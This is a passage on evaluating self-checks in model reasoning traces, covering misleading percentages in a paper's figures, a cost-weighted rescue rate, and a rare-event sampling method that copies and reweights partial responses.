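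Percentages can mislead when their denominators are missing. *FoE* compares later solutions in a trace with the first. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, it reports 15.5 per cent as right then wrong, 79.1 per cent as wrong both times and 5.4 per cent as wrong then right. These add up to 100 because they exclude cases that were right both times. The paper describes figures such as the 79.1 as the share of wrong first solutions that stayed wrong, but that share is 79.1/(79.1 + 5.4), or about 94 per cent. Readers can't calculate the damage rate from these figures, because it depends on the number of cases that were right both times.

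A paper that uses the four conditions should also give the number of problems, the length of the continuations in each condition and the share of suppressed continuations that still contained a check.

### Weighting failures by their cost

Counts treat every failure alike, but an agent that deletes the wrong file does more harm than one that misformats a table. Suppose 49 of 50 failing runs would each cost £1 and the other would cost £1,000. One check rescues 20 of the cheap failures, and another rescues only the expensive one. Their rescue rates are 40 and 2 per cent, but the first saves £20 and the second saves £1,000. A cost-weighted rescue rate makes this visible:

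cost-weighted rescue rate = cost of the failures rescued / cost of all failures

The figure is about 2 per cent for the first check and 95 per cent for the second. The same weighting should apply to any damage the checks do, and the price of the extra tokens on every run is subtracted from the total.

People will disagree about how bad it is to damage a right answer, which is another reason to publish the counts first. BiVerify rescued 261 wrong answers and damaged 22 right ones. Leaving aside the cost of running it, the program does more good than harm unless damaging a right answer is nearly 12 times as bad as correcting a wrong one is good.

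Weighting failures by severity makes the estimate less certain, because it may depend on a handful of runs. In the example, it depends almost entirely on whether the check catches one failure. A researcher who cares about severe failures therefore needs many examples of them, but ordinary sampling finds few. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 runs, collecting 200 failing prefixes takes about 200,000 runs. Rare failures can still matter a great deal in use. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, point out that ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, so behaviour with a probability of one in a million could occur thousands of times daily.

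Their method could reduce the computation the search needs. It pauses many partly written responses at intervals and uses the network's internal activity to group them by how likely they seem to end in the rare event. It then copies responses in sparsely filled groups and drops some from crowded ones, while keeping each group's total weight the same. For example, if 10 of 1,000 responses fall into a promising group, the method might turn them into 100 copies, each with a tenth of the original weight. The copies continue differently because the model chooses its words partly at random. Badly chosen groups make the estimated probability less precise but don't bias it.

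Liu and colleagues tested this on safety-related tasks such as generating toxic stories, so using it to find wrong first answers would be new. Copies also share their early text, so they may share the same error. A hundred failing prefixes descended from ten responses would therefore need the same treatment as repeated runs on one problem, and might provide little evidence about how a check would handle a different severe failure.
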